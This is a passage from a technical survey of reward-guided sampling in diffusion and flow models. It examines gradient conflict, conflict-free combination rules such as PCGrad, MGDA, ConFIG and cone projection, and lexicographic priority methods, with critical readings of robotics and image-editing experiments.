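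Cancellation also makes other errors more serious. Suppose that two separate networks supply the rewards and that their gradients have independent errors of similar size. The error in the sum is the same size whatever the angle between the gradients, but the sum itself gets shorter as they conflict more. Two gradients of length 1 have a sum of length 2 if they point the same way and only 0.45 if their cosine is −0.9. The same error is then about 4.5 times as large relative to the sum, and the direction of the step may be mostly noise.

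There is also a mathematical connection between angles and the missing covariance. Let f1(x_s) be the average of e^r1 over the endpoints that could follow from a later state x_s, and define f2 in the same way for the second reward. These are running forecasts of the two exponentiated rewards. If an unguided sampler with random noise of strength σ_s continues from x_t, then

Cov(e^r1, e^r2) = E[∫σ_s²·∇f1(x_s)·∇f2(x_s) ds]

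where the integral runs from t to 1. (For straight paths from Gaussian noise, σ_s² is 2(1 − s)/s.) Each random disturbance changes both forecasts. They move together if their gradients point the same way and apart if the gradients are opposed, and these joint movements add up to the covariance.

Angles therefore matter, but the relevant ones are between the exact guidance terms at all later states, with weights that depend on the gradients' lengths. The cosine between plug-in gradients at the current state is a very rough substitute. If the exact terms are perpendicular at every later state, the covariance is zero and the separate terms add up correctly. Aligned terms produce a positive covariance, which caused the excess in the example with two identical rewards. So even with exact guidance terms, the error does not grow steadily as the cosine falls from 1.

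In training, gradient conflict also seems only loosely connected to performance. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted the pairs of tasks whose gradients had a negative cosine in each epoch and found that conflict did not correlate well with performance. *ForkMerge* (2023) started from the same half-trained model each time, took one training step with an additional task and measured whether performance on the main task fell. The harm was not strongly correlated with the cosine, and it could be more severe when the gradients agreed closely. It also depended heavily on the weight given to the additional task.

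*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that conflict was associated with higher curvature during training, but that the effect of conflict on the training loss could not by itself explain how well tasks helped one another. If conflict and curvature are also associated in guidance, a high conflict score could predict failures that curvature causes. Like the earlier evidence from training, this still needs to be tested in a sampler.

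Hamidieh and colleagues give a reason to interpret angles in weight space cautiously. They trained 20 language models on different rewards, and the changes to the weights were nearly perpendicular, but the resulting changes in output probabilities were much more closely related, with about half as many effective directions as the rewards themselves.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The three-cluster benchmark can't yet show whether gradient conflict causes the error, because its hard case probably also has the most distant target. The shared peak in the energy-trap example of Yu and colleagues is at (8, −8), which suggests that this cluster has the labels [1, 0]. The early predicted endpoint is near the average of all the data, at about (5.3, 3.3). That point is 11.6 units from (8, −8), compared with 5.4 and 8.5 from the other two clusters. The classifiers' slopes near the average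 may give little information about a cluster so far away, whether or not the slopes conflict.

Other samplers did not have this difficulty at [1, 0], so the target is not hard in itself. GLASS-FKS covered 90.8% there, compared with 88.8% and 88.6% for the other two pairs of labels. Guidance Matching, which trains a network on samples from the target, covered 84.5%, compared with 82.3% and 86.2%. But neither method adds reward gradients at the predicted endpoint, so both avoid the conflict and the poor endpoint estimate together, and their results cannot be used to separate the two effects.

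A better test would compare three samplers on the benchmark, with the same noise and short steps. The first would follow the gradient of V12, the second would add the separate gradients of V1 and V2, and the third would use plug-in guidance. The test is feasible because the data are a known mixture of Gaussians, so one can draw thousands of possible endpoints from any x_t without running the generator. The gap between the first two would measure what adding the separate gradients leaves out, and the gap between the second and third would measure the damage from relying on a single predicted endpoint.

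To test the effect of distance, one could move the labels [1, 0] to the cluster at (8, 8) and retrain the classifiers. If coverage recovers even though the cosines stay low, distance was the problem. To test ruggedness, one could make the classifiers change more gradually between clusters and compare each version with its own exact target.

The cosine should also be tested directly as a predictor of the difference between plug-in and exact guidance. One can record both at each state on a fixed set of paths, along with the curvature of the total reward and the spread of the possible endpoints. The paths have to be the same for every pair of rewards. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) found that, in training, cosines reflected the relation between tasks well when both gradients came from the same molecules, and progressively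 less well as the two sets of molecules overlapped less. If the cosine still helps to predict the difference once the curvature and spread are known, it would be worth computing at every step. If not, a user would learn more by measuring the curvature and spread directly.

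## Does combining the gradients differently remove the conflict?

Plug-in guidance follows only the total reward, so it can lower one reward as long as the total rises. A sampler that computes the gradients separately can combine them differently. Researchers developed most of the rules for combining gradients to train one network on several tasks, and these rules treat all tasks, or here all rewards, as equally important. With two rewards, a short step under any of the main rules lowers neither reward to first order, but the finished samples don't always improve.

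### Four ways to find a common direction

PCGrad, the training method mentioned earlier, works on pairs. If the cosine between g_1 and g_2 is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g_1′ = g_1 − ((g_1·g_2) / ‖g_2‖²)·g_2

g_2′ = g_2 − ((g_1·g_2) / ‖g_1‖²)·g_1

The sampler then follows g_1′ + g_2′. Each edited gradient is perpendicular to the other original gradient, so the step changes reward j in proportion to ‖g_j‖²·(1 − cos²φ), which is never negative. When the cosine is zero or positive, PCGrad is the same as plain guidance.

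The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, MGDA, looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

d = Σλ_j·g_j, with weights λ_j that are non-negative, sum to 1 and make ‖d‖ as small as possible

*SPREAD* (Hotegni and Peitz, 2025) credits the rule to Désidéri (2012). The shortest average, d, is useful because a small step along it raises every reward, unless d is zero, which happens exactly at the Pareto stationary points. The step raises every reward because each gradient's inner product with d is at least ‖d‖². If one were smaller, shifting a little weight to that gradient would give an average shorter than d.

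ConFIG, short for conflict-free inverse gradient, scales every gradient to length 1 and looks for a direction that makes the same angle with all of them. Hattler and colleagues give a formula for this direction, which stacks the unit gradients as the rows of a matrix, multiplies the matrix's pseudoinverse by a vector of ones and scales the result to length 1. The length of the step is the sum of the inner products between this direction and the original gradients, so it shrinks as the conflict gets worse.

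Projection onto a cone starts from the sampler's proposed step. The cone contains every step s with g_j·s ≥ 0 for all j, that is, the steps that lower no reward to first order. If the proposed step is outside the cone, the rule replaces it with the nearest step in the cone.

### One long gradient and one short one

Suppose a strong reward has the gradient (10, 0) and a weak one has (−0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between them is −0.8. PCGrad changes the strong reward's gradient to (3.6, 4.8) and the weak reward's to (0, 0.6), which add up to (3.6, 5.4). MGDA gives the strong reward's gradient a weight of 1/13 and the weak reward's 12/13. The changes below are first-order, per unit of step size.

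| Rule | Step | Change in strong reward | Change in weak reward | Weight of short gradient relative to long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (9.2, 0.6) | +92 | −7 | 1 |
| Cone projection of the plain sum | (3.6, 4.8) | +36 | 0 | 8 |
| PCGrad | (3.6, 5.4) | +36 | +0.36 | 8.3 |
| ConFIG | (1.1, 3.3) | +11 | +1.1 | 10 |
| MGDA | (0.03, 0.55) | +0.31 | +0.31 | 12 |

Plain addition lowers the weak reward, while PCGrad, ConFIG and MGDA raise both. Every step in the table is a weighted sum of the same two gradients, and the three methods differ from plain addition only in the weights, as the last column shows. Any relative weight between 8 and 12.5 for the short gradient would raise both rewards.

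The steps also differ greatly in length. MGDA's step is about a seventeenth as long as the plain sum's, so a sampler that switched to MGDA at the same guidance strength λ_t would be close to unguided. A fair comparison requires tuning λ_t separately for each rule.

This protection reduces the gain in total reward. The plain sum raises the total by 85, PCGrad by about 36 and MGDA by 0.6. Someone who wants a face that is recognisably both sad and happy might accept the smaller gain, but there is no obvious reason to accept it when the goal is to sample from the reward-tilted target, which depends only on the total.

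### Gradients of equal length

When the two gradients have the same length, both fractions in the PCGrad formulas equal cos φ, and

g_1′ + g_2′ = (1 − cos φ)·(g_1 + g_2)

When two conflicting reward gradients have equal norms, PCGrad steps in the same direction as their plain sum, but the step is longer by a factor of 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. This factor is also the conflict score for two rewards. At a cosine of −0.9, PCGrad is equivalent to plain guidance at 1.9 times the strength.

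MGDA gives (g_1 + g_2)/2, which also points along the sum. ConFIG's equal-angle direction does too, and projection onto the cone leaves the sum unchanged because the sum already lowers neither reward. So when two rewards have equally strong gradients, none of the four rules changes the direction of the guidance to avoid a conflict. They can only change its length, and a sampler that rescales guidance to a fixed length removes even that difference.

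This suggests using plain guidance, with its strength multiplied by 1 − cos φ wherever the cosine is negative, as a control in any test of PCGrad. If its results match PCGrad's, the projection itself contributed nothing.

### Three or more rewards

With more than two gradients, PCGrad compares each one with the others in random order and adds up the edited versions. Hattler and colleagues point out that the sum can still oppose one of the original gradients. Take the gradients (1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 1). A step along (1, 2, 4) would raise all three rewards equally. Comparing them in the order listed gives a step of about (−0.67, 0.33, 1.67), which lowers the reward with the gradient (1, 0, 0). The reverse order gives about (0.17, 0.17, 1.33), which lowers none. The random order can therefore determine whether a step from the same state lowers a reward.

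ConFIG doesn't depend on order in this way, but an equal-angle direction doesn't always exist. In the earlier example, where four gradients are identical and the fifth is their exact opposite, the pseudoinverse returns a least-squares compromise that points along the four. If all five gradients have equal length, ConFIG's step equals their plain sum, which lowers the fifth reward. MGDA returns zero in this case. Hattler and colleagues' guarantee for ConFIG holds when the gradients are linearly independent, as the gradients of a handful of rewards on a large image normally would be.

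A later step can also undo the guarantee, as Adam can in training. To counter this, Hattler and colleagues propose Cautious ConFIG, which sets to zero every coordinate where Adam's output and ConFIG's direction have opposite signs, and scales up the rest. It improved on ordinary ConFIG by 19% to 28% on three physics problems. This mask ensures agreement with ConFIG's direction, but not necessarily with each separate gradient. A stricter mask could require agreement with every gradient, but with five gradients it would keep only about 3% of the coordinates if signs were random.

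Samplers don't usually use Adam, but they add the base velocity after combining the reward gradients. The base velocity can lower a reward, just as Adam can raise a loss by reshaping the combined gradient, so the whole sampling step may not be conflict-free even if the guidance is.

### Weights that change during the run

If the rules amount to reweighting, one can also choose the weights by other means. Susladkar, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, generate and edit images under up to six rewards, which score such things as the match between image and prompt, the location of an edit and how much people would like the picture. They put all rewards on a common scale, using each one's running mean and standard deviation, and give reward i the weight

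w_i = softmax_i(β·(τ_i + κ_fb·δ_i + κ_sch·h_i(t)))

The softmax makes all weights positive and makes them sum to 1. The starting value τ_i depends on whether the requested edit is an addition, a removal or a style change. The term δ_i is the amount by which reward i fell at the last step, or zero if it rose, and h_i(t) shifts the emphasis as the run proceeds. The step size also varies, and is larger when the total reward is low.

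Of these terms, δ_i comes closest to handling conflict. When a reward drops by δ, its weight is multiplied by exp(β·κ_fb·δ) relative to the weight of a reward that didn't drop. In the example above, the weak reward stops falling only when its weight is 8 times that of the strong one, so β·κ_fb·δ would have to reach about 2.1. The weights don't depend on the angles between gradients. They change in the same way whether another reward, the base velocity or random noise caused the drop, and they change one step late.

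On GenEval, a benchmark that checks the objects, counts, colours and positions in generated images, the method raised the image model Flux's score from 0.64 to 0.81. An earlier reward-based method, ReNO, reached 0.72. These scores come from the supplement to *RewardFlow* (Susladkar, 2026), which attributes the advantage to more varied rewards as well as to the adaptive weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. The supplement also plots all six rewards rising together over a run, but this would happen under fixed weights too if the rewards hardly conflicted.

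The supplement describes the sampler as targeting a tilted density much like the one defined earlier. But the derivation replaces the base model's score with its velocity, which is a different quantity in a flow model. The weights also depend on how the rewards changed during the current run, so no single total reward defines the tilt.

### PCGrad inside a sampler

Yu and colleagues compared PCGrad with plain plug-in guidance on all their tasks. The figures for the three Gaussians show coverage of the right cluster when the requested labels are [1, 0], and the figures for the other tasks are success rates.

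| Test | Plain guidance | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians | 71.7% | 75.2% |
| Maze, two fixed obstacles | 16% | 27% |
| Maze, two goals | 23% | 32% |
| Maze, two moving obstacles | 42% | 46% |
| Maze, one fixed and one moving obstacle | 12% | 18% |
| Cube stacking, two obstacles | 12% | 0% |
| Cube stacking, two obstacles and smooth motion | 9% | 0% |
| Cube picking, two obstacles | 58% | 10% |
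| Cube picking, fixed goal | 46% | 7% |

On the Gaussians, PCGrad gives a modest gain, closing roughly a quarter of the gap between plain guidance and a perfect sampler, which would score about 86.5%. The classifiers' average probability for the requested labels also rose, from 89.6% to 92.5%. On the label pairs with little conflict, PCGrad and plain guidance were within 0.2 points of each other, as expected, because PCGrad changes the gradients only when the cosine between them is negative.

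The maze gains range from 4 to 11 points. The smallest gain is hard to distinguish from chance, since both success rates varied by more than 2 points between random seeds. Even with the largest gain, nearly three quarters of the routes fail.

PCGrad made the robot arm perform much worse. In cube stacking with two obstacles, collisions and other violations rose from 1.2 to 1.5 per attempt, so keeping too far from the obstacles was not the only reason the arm failed.

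Yu and colleagues attribute PCGrad's weakness to the sampler's inability to retry a step from the same state. This may be part of the reason, but the sampler has the same limitation in the mazes, where PCGrad helped. Guidance strength is another possible cause. Where the gradients have similar lengths, PCGrad multiplies the guidance by up to 2, and plain guidance had already cut success at stacking from 100% to 12%. Stronger guidance may disrupt a precise grasp more than a maze route. The control suggested above, plain guidance at matched strength, would test this.

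The results for faces are mixed. Compared with plain guidance, PCGrad kept the person more recognisable, raising identity similarity from 0.543 to 0.602, and the CLIP-IQA quality score stayed at 0.535. On BLIP-ITM, which estimates whether an image and a text match, the score for the first prompt of each pair rose from 0.521 to 0.650, but the score for the second fell from 0.528 to 0.337. (The printed average for PCGrad is 0.444, although these two scores average 0.494. Both are below plain guidance's 0.525.) VQAScore, which asks a language model that can see the image whether it matches the text, shows the same pattern, with the second prompt's score falling from 0.753 to 0.371.

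"Sad" was the first prompt in every pair, so PCGrad produced faces that were clearly sad but often lacked the second attribute (angry, happy or curly-haired). Some of the gain in identity may come from leaving out half of the edit. The imbalance is surprising because PCGrad should protect the weaker reward at each step. Protecting both rewards to first order at every step therefore doesn't ensure a balanced final result.

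### The cone rule on design problems

*Learning Where to Steer* (Lu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses cone projection to generate designs, such as engineering parts and neural network architectures, that must do well on several objectives at once. The sampler can't measure the true objectives, so it relies on proxies, which are networks trained on a fixed set of past designs and their scores.

Their rule, RFM-Cone, forms a preferred step and then projects it onto the cone. To form the step, it scales each proxy's gradient at the predicted endpoint to length 1 and gives it the weight 2w_j − π_j, where w_j is the share of emphasis the user wants for objective j and π_j is the objective's current share of the normalised scores. An objective below its wanted share gets more weight. One above twice its wanted share gets a negative weight, so the preferred step may lower it, but the projection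 prevents this. If the projection is zero, the sampler uses the MGDA direction. The sampler applies guidance only late in the run, when the predicted endpoint is more reliable, with a length that is a fixed fraction of the base velocity's.

Lu and colleagues prove that no proxy falls to first order. For a small enough step, every proxy whose gradient has a positive inner product with the step rises, and the others change only at second order. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee the same result for the true objectives, since the proxies become less accurate away from the data. Near a Pareto stationary point, the common direction can also be very short, and stretching it to the fixed length may make the step too long for the guarantee to hold, as in the chattering described earlier.

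The proof covers a step taken at x̂1, where the proxies' gradients are computed, but the sampler moves x_t. Suppose the gradients at x̂1 are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The step (3, 1) is in the cone because it raises one reward and leaves the other unchanged. If the Jacobian from x_t to x̂1 shrinks the first axis tenfold, moving x_t by (3, 1) moves the endpoint by (0.3, 1), and the reward with the gradient (1, −3) falls. To avoid this, the sampler would have to build the cone from gradients with respect to x_t, which requires a backward pass through the generator.

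In tests on 47 design tasks, Lu and colleagues ranked 18 methods and the original dataset by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of designs matches or beats. RFM-Cone had an average rank of 8.13, the best of the methods that use a generative model. Without guidance, the same system only adjusts the initial noise, and its average rank was 8.93. A method that searches the proxies directly, with no generator, had the best average rank overall, 8.07.

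More than half of the improvement in rank from 8.93 to 8.13 is possible without the cone or any other rule against conflict. Two other kinds of guidance in the same system follow a weighted sum of the gradients, restricted to directions that matter for the objectives or fit the data, and they ranked 8.36 and 8.49. The cone ranked better than these two by 0.2 to 0.4, which is not much larger than the variation between random seeds.

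The gains were also uneven. RFM-Cone improved the rank from 12.40 to 9.80 on one family of synthetic problems, but only from 9.64 to 9.63 on the 15 engineering problems. Average sampling time for 256 designs rose from 2.2 to 12.3 seconds, partly because the projection takes longer with more objectives.

### Where no step raises every reward

At a Pareto stationary point, MGDA and cone projection add no guidance, so the sample follows the base velocity alone. PCGrad and ConFIG also add no guidance when two gradients are exactly opposite. Plain guidance may still move the sample in that case, because one gradient can be longer than the other.

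This changes the outcome for the earlier "happy" and "sad" rewards on a line, with peaks at 3 and −3. Without a base velocity, plain guidance moves a sample from 2 to the compromise at 0. The four rules leave it at 2, because the gradients are exactly opposite everywhere between the peaks. Under these rules, a sample that starts at 5 stops near 3, as it did when the sampler rescaled each gradient separately. Neither reward falls along the way, but the starting noise determines the compromise.

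Stopping there is defensible because any move would make one reward worse, but stopping isn't defensible at every Pareto stationary point. Hotegni and Peitz note that some of these points are not optimal, and the two-bump rewards described earlier have many of that kind. At x = 3.5, the first reward (bumps at 0 and 6) rises to the right and the second (bumps at 0 and 8) rises to the left. All four rules give zero there, although the total reward is only about 0.3. Plain guidance would carry the sample to 7, where the total is 1.56. The best point is at 0, but reaching it would briefly lower the first reward, which the rules don't allow.

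A one-dimensional example exaggerates the problem because two gradients on a line can only point in the same direction or in opposite directions. In many dimensions, two smooth rewards typically have exactly opposite gradients only along certain curves. Plain guidance still stops only at particular points on such a curve, while the conflict-free rules can stop anywhere along it.

Conflict-free rules can also introduce an error where plain guidance has none. Let the data follow a standard Gaussian and let the rewards be 3x and −2x. The total reward is x, so the reward-tilted target is the same Gaussian with its mean moved to 1. Plug-in guidance with the right strength schedule samples this target exactly, because the reward is linear and the data are Gaussian. The two reward gradients point in opposite directions at every state, so the conflict-free rules leave the mean at 0.

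Hotegni and Peitz built a sampler, SPREAD, around common directions and found a related weakness in tests. It is designed to produce a set of good trade-offs instead of one sample. At each step, a diffusion model removes some noise from 200 candidates, and the sampler then moves each candidate roughly along its MGDA direction. A repulsion term pushes candidates apart when their scores are too similar, and a small random disturbance adds variety. The sampler accepts a step size only if it improves the objectives enough, and it keeps the best trade-offs found at any point in the run.

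SPREAD had or tied for the highest hypervolume on 9 of 11 test problems. When Hotegni and Peitz removed the repulsion and the disturbance, so that candidates followed only the common directions, the candidates all ended at a single point on each of three problems. On a fourth, an engineering task, hypervolume fell from 133.8 to 8.7. The example on the line shows how such a collapse can happen, since every sample that starts to the right of 3 ends near 3.

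The repulsion weakens the guarantee. Hotegni and Peitz prove that each step improves every objective only when the repulsion is off, and they say good coverage needs a moderate amount of it. On two of the 11 problems, the version without either addition did slightly better.

### When every shared direction leaves the data

A step that lowers no reward can still make the sample less realistic. In the earlier example, the gradients are (1, 0.3) and (−1, 0.3), where the first coordinate runs along the data and the second leads away from them. The gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.83, so PCGrad multiplies their plain sum, (0, 0.6), by about 1.83. The sample therefore moves directly away from the data, almost twice as fast as under plain guidance.

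Choosing another conflict-free direction wouldn't help much here. The cone contains only directions within 17 degrees of the one that leads straight away from the data, so every step that satisfies both rewards leaves the data. In general, when two gradients meet at an angle φ, the steps in their plane that lower neither reward form a wedge of 180° − φ. This wedge narrows as the conflict worsens, and the combination rules don't ensure that it includes a realistic direction.

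One could treat realism as a third reward with gradient (0, −1). The cone then contains only the zero step, and MGDA also returns zero. The sample therefore follows the base velocity alone, which protects it but leaves both of the user's rewards out of the update.

Susladkar and colleagues instead add a term to the weighted sum to encourage realism. When editing a photograph, their sampler also follows the gradient of a penalty equal to half the squared distance between the predicted endpoint and the original photograph, both in the generator's compressed representation. Strong rewards can outweigh this penalty because it is only one term in the sum. It also keeps the sample near the original photograph, not near realistic pictures in general, and the sampler turns it off when generating from text alone.

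## What changes when one reward has priority over another?

Users often have an order of priority for their rewards, but PCGrad, MGDA and similar rules don't use it. For example, a delivery robot should keep off people's lawns, but not if that means taking a route over a kerb it can't climb. Researchers call such an order lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Most of this research uses costs instead of rewards, so lower values are better and the sampler moves against the gradient.

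### Why a weight can't guarantee the order

Suppose a planner for a delivery robot gives each route one penalty point per metre of lawn and 20 per impassable kerb, then picks the route with the lowest total. If a delivery involves at most 10 metres of lawn, the planner never chooses a kerb to avoid grass. On a longer delivery, crossing a kerb might avoid 30 metres of lawn. That lowers the total by 10, so the planner picks a route the robot can't complete. Raising the kerb penalty to 50 fixes this case but fails when crossing a kerb would avoid 60 metres of lawn.

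*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, by Jia and How, argues against weighted sums because, with any fixed weight, a large enough reduction in the lower-priority cost can outweigh an increase in the higher-priority one. The weight therefore preserves the priority order only if the developer knows in advance how large each cost can get.

Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, prove the stronger result that when costs vary continuously, no formula combining them into a single number can reproduce a lexicographic order. For every value of the first cost, the formula would need a separate interval of numbers for the possible values of the second. The first cost has uncountably many values, but only countably many separate intervals fit on the number line. Whole-number costs are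 an exception, because the gaps between values of the first cost leave room for the second.

The reward-tilted target also depends on a single total, so it can't express a strict order over continuous costs. Methods that enforce priorities have a different target, so distance from the reward-tilted one is not a fair measure of their success.

A very large weight comes closer to a strict order, but *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) notes that it makes the objective ill-conditioned, which makes solvers unstable. The earlier overshoot example shows why. Multiplying a cost by 1,000 also multiplies its curvature by 1,000, so the steps have to be about 1,000 times shorter, and the preference hardly improves.

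Under a strict order, the second cost would almost never matter in practice, because two real routes almost never tie exactly on the first. Razzaq and colleagues therefore let the user set a tolerance within which two costs count as equal.

### The dynamic-barrier step

Jia and How build the priority order into each update. They adapt a training method from *Automatic and Harmless Regularization with Constrained and Lexicographic Optimization* (Gong, Liu and Liu, 2021). Let c be the priority cost and f the preference cost. If the sampler moves from x to x − η·d, where η is a small step size, then to first order c falls by η·(∇c·d) and f falls by η·(∇f·d).

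With only the preference to consider, the sampler would use d = ∇f. The dynamic barrier adds the condition that the priority cost must fall at a rate of at least φ, and looks for the nearest direction that meets it:

minimise ½·‖d − ∇f‖² subject to ∇c·d ≥ φ

If ∇f already meets the condition, nothing changes. Otherwise, the nearest acceptable direction lies on the boundary ∇c·d = φ. The boundary is perpendicular to ∇c, so the shortest way to reach it from ∇f is along ∇c:

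d = ∇f + λ·∇c

Substituting this into ∇c·d = φ gives the multiplier:

λ = max((φ − ∇f·∇c) / ‖∇c‖², 0)

Suppose the preference gradient is (1, 0), the priority gradient is (−0.8, 0.6) and the required rate is 0.1. The inner product of the gradients is −0.8, so following the preference alone would raise the priority cost at a rate of 0.8. The priority gradient has length 1, so λ = 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and the direction is (0.28, 0.54). The priority cost then falls at the required rate of 0.1, and the preference cost still falls, but at a rate of 0.28 instead of 1.

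With a required rate of 0, the direction would be (0.36, 0.48). This is the preference gradient after PCGrad's projection, but PCGrad would also project the priority gradient and add the result to the step.

Raising the required rate φ can make the preference worse. Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, use the same projection to train networks. For gradients of length 1 with cosine s, they show that the preference cost falls at the rate 1 + φ·s − s². In the example this is 0.36 − 0.8·φ, so the preference cost starts to rise once φ exceeds 0.45. Varam and AlHajri reverse the labels, calling the cost whose gradient the step follows "primary" and the constrained cost "secondary". But in a severe conflict the constrained cost still improves while the "primary" one can get worse, so the constrained cost has priority in practice.

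Jia and How set the required rate to

φ = min(α·c, β·‖∇c‖²)

The first term requires faster progress when the priority cost is high, and the second is the cap described earlier. With β = 1, the step never has to lower c faster than plain descent on c would.

The dynamic barrier can move a sample that the conflict-free rules would leave stuck. In the earlier example on a line, where "happy" peaks at 3 and "sad" at −3, giving "happy" priority moves a sample from 2 towards 3, which lowers the "sad" reward.

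At x = 3, however, the priority gradient is zero, so Jia and How's rule follows the preference alone. With η = 0.1, the next step takes the sample to 2.4 and raises the priority cost from 0 to 0.18. The rule's guarantee covers only the first-order change in the priority cost, which is zero at this point. This increase doesn't occur if the priority cost is zero throughout a safe region and the step stays inside that region.

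### Kerbs before lawns

Jia and How tested the method in a simulated town with 60 door-to-door deliveries over straight-line distances of 9 to 66 metres. Every delivery had a pavement route that the robot could drive, but 55 of the straight lines crossed a lawn and 43 crossed a step of at least 10 centimetres. A pretrained diffusion model, NavDP, generated 16 short paths at a time. The priority cost came from a lidar map of risky ground and the preference cost from a map of the lawns.

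After adjusting all 16 paths, the method uses the same priority order to choose among them. It first keeps the paths whose priority cost is within a tolerance of the lowest. From those it keeps the paths with the lowest preference cost, and from those the ones that make the most progress. Each figure in the table is an average over three runs of all 60 deliveries. The weighted sums shown use the three best of the 12 settings searched.

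| Method | Deliveries completed | Metres on lawn | Deliveries with no lawn | Failures at a high step | Metres driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.3 | 9.24 | 17.3 | 12.0 | 27.2 |
| Selection only | 48.0 | 7.01 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 27.2 |
| Weighted sums | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 | 22.3–23.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 27.4–27.7 |
| Dynamic barrier | 56.0 | 2.60 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 36.9 |

The dynamic barrier did better than the weighted sums on both costs, especially on the lawn, the lower-priority cost. This is probably because it can follow the lawn gradient at full strength wherever this doesn't make the ground riskier, whereas a fixed weight has to be safe even at the worst kerb.

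The routes were also more than 9 metres longer on average. The five extra deliveries completed can't explain this, because each would have to add over 100 metres. Some of the extra distance was probably unnecessary, since the pavement route was typically only 4% longer than the shortest route that ignored lawns. Jia and How observe that the robot sometimes has to try a shortcut before ruling it out.

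In this test, all the adjustments came after the last denoising step, as 15 small updates to each finished path. Jia and How found that later denoising could partly undo earlier changes. The results therefore support using priorities to edit finished paths, but provide little evidence about conflicts at intermediate states.

### Where a fixed weight does as well

Jia and How applied the barrier during sampling with π0, a flow model that controls a robot arm. In eight tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the arm had to carry an object to a target. Avoiding solid objects had priority over a preference for keeping clear of certain items. The barrier acted after each of the ten Euler steps, using the unfinished path rather than a prediction of the finished path.

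Here the barrier and a tuned weighted sum performed about equally well. The success rate was 81% with the barrier, 78% with the weighted sum and 72% without steering. With the barrier, the object travelled 0.355 metres inside the zone it was supposed to avoid, compared with 0.348 metres with the weighted sum and 0.408 metres without steering. Jia and How expected this result because the tasks are short and the costs vary little in size, so one weight can preserve the priority order throughout.

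The costs apply to a predicted path, which the robot may not follow. Before calibration, the predicted movement was 315 millimetres when the arm moved 98. Jia and How corrected for this with a fitted scale factor, which reduced the typical error at the end of the path to 19 millimetres.

Tuning was examined in a third test, the avoiding task from the D3IL benchmark. A robot arm moves a rod past three rows of cylinders, and the user asks for a particular gap in each row. Moving sideways towards the requested gap also brings the rod closer to a cylinder, so the two gradients directly oppose each other.

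The barrier reached 100% success for every tested α from 0.1 to 1,000, but the weighted sum reached it only when collision avoidance had a weight of 1. The weighted sum's success rate was 35% with no weight on collision avoidance and 90% at weights of 10 or more. At high weights, the rod kept away from the gaps, and the robot no longer followed the requested route.

Part of this tolerance is built into the formula for φ. Once α·c exceeds β·‖∇c‖², raising α further has no effect. Varying β, which sets that limit, would be a harder test. Longer steps weakened the first-order protection. When Jia and How increased the step size fourfold, success fell to 75% with the barrier and to 56% with a weight of 1. With the longer steps, a weight of 0.1 did almost as well as the barrier, at 73%, but it had been slightly worse with short steps.

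The order can have more than two levels, with a separate required rate for each higher-priority cost. If the conditions are incompatible, the method relaxes the lowest-ranked ones first. In a two-dimensional example that ranked walls first, lawns second and path length third, none of the 200 paths went more than a centimetre into a wall. Using weights of 30 for walls and 3 for lawns instead gave a similar result, but when the lawn weight was 10, 189 of the 200 paths entered a wall.

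### Safe steps into dead ends

Twelve of the 180 barrier-guided deliveries failed. Three were simulator faults, and in six the robot wandered because the model couldn't represent a goal behind the robot. In the other three, steering led the robot onto ground with low values under both cost functions, where it got stuck because it couldn't climb back onto the pavement.

*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) reports the same weakness in a different system. A diffusion model had learned two routes for a simulated vehicle, and a new no-go zone blocked one of them. A safety filter, which changes each action as little as necessary to satisfy a safety condition, kept the vehicle out of the zone but left it short of the goal in 20% of runs.

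Their alternative draws several action sequences from the model, discards the unsafe ones, and favors the remaining ones after which the model is likely to keep proposing safe actions. Looking eight decisions ahead raised success from 81% to 99%, but looking one, two or four ahead gave only 80% to 83%. A filter that planned 20 time steps ahead using only the vehicle's dynamics reached 75%. A short look-ahead may therefore not be enough, and a longer one has to account for what the model itself will do next. The better method took 10 to 50 times as long per decision as the version without look-ahead.

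### Editing a photograph without losing the original

Strict priority doesn't suit photo editing, because if fidelity to the original always came first, the best result would be the unedited photo. Zhang and Chen therefore require fidelity only down to a threshold ε.

Their edit reward uses CLIP to compare the predicted endpoint with two captions. It is the similarity to the requested caption minus the similarity to the original one. The fidelity reward is minus the squared distance between the original photograph and a predicted endpoint that the generator computes with the original caption. After each ordinary sampling step, the method refines x_t three times, as follows:

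1. Take a separate trial step along each reward gradient, giving x_edit = x_t + α·∇r_edit(x_t) and x_fid = x_t + β·∇r_fid(x_t).
2. Recompute the predicted endpoint from each trial point and form the look-ahead objective L = r_edit(x_edit) + λ·r_fid(x_fid).
3. Return to x_t and move it along the gradient of L.
4. If fidelity is now below ε, take up to three corrective steps along the fidelity gradient.

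Here α and β are the lengths of the trial steps, and λ is a fixed weight. The standard version treats the trial displacement as constant when it differentiates L, which reduces the curvature term given earlier from 2αHg to αHg. Computing the full derivative took 392 seconds per image instead of 186 and used more than twice as much memory.

Sampling continues even if three corrections don't restore fidelity, so the threshold is not a hard limit. On a subset of their benchmark, with 84 refinements per image, Zhang and Chen counted an average of 52.6 violations and 139.9 corrections. That is about 2.7 corrections per violation, so at least about two thirds of the violations used all three corrections.

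### Better-aligned gradients, similar pictures

Zhang and Chen measured the cosine between the edit and fidelity gradients at every sampling step and averaged it over the run. They compared look-ahead with a simpler "edit-first" rule, which moves along the edit gradient and then applies the same corrections. At every threshold they tried, look-ahead had the higher average cosine and fewer fidelity violations.

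Samples pass through different states under the two rules, so the cosine may be higher because look-ahead kept the sample where the gradients conflict less, not because it resolved the conflict at any particular state. The average over a run also doesn't show when the conflict occurs.

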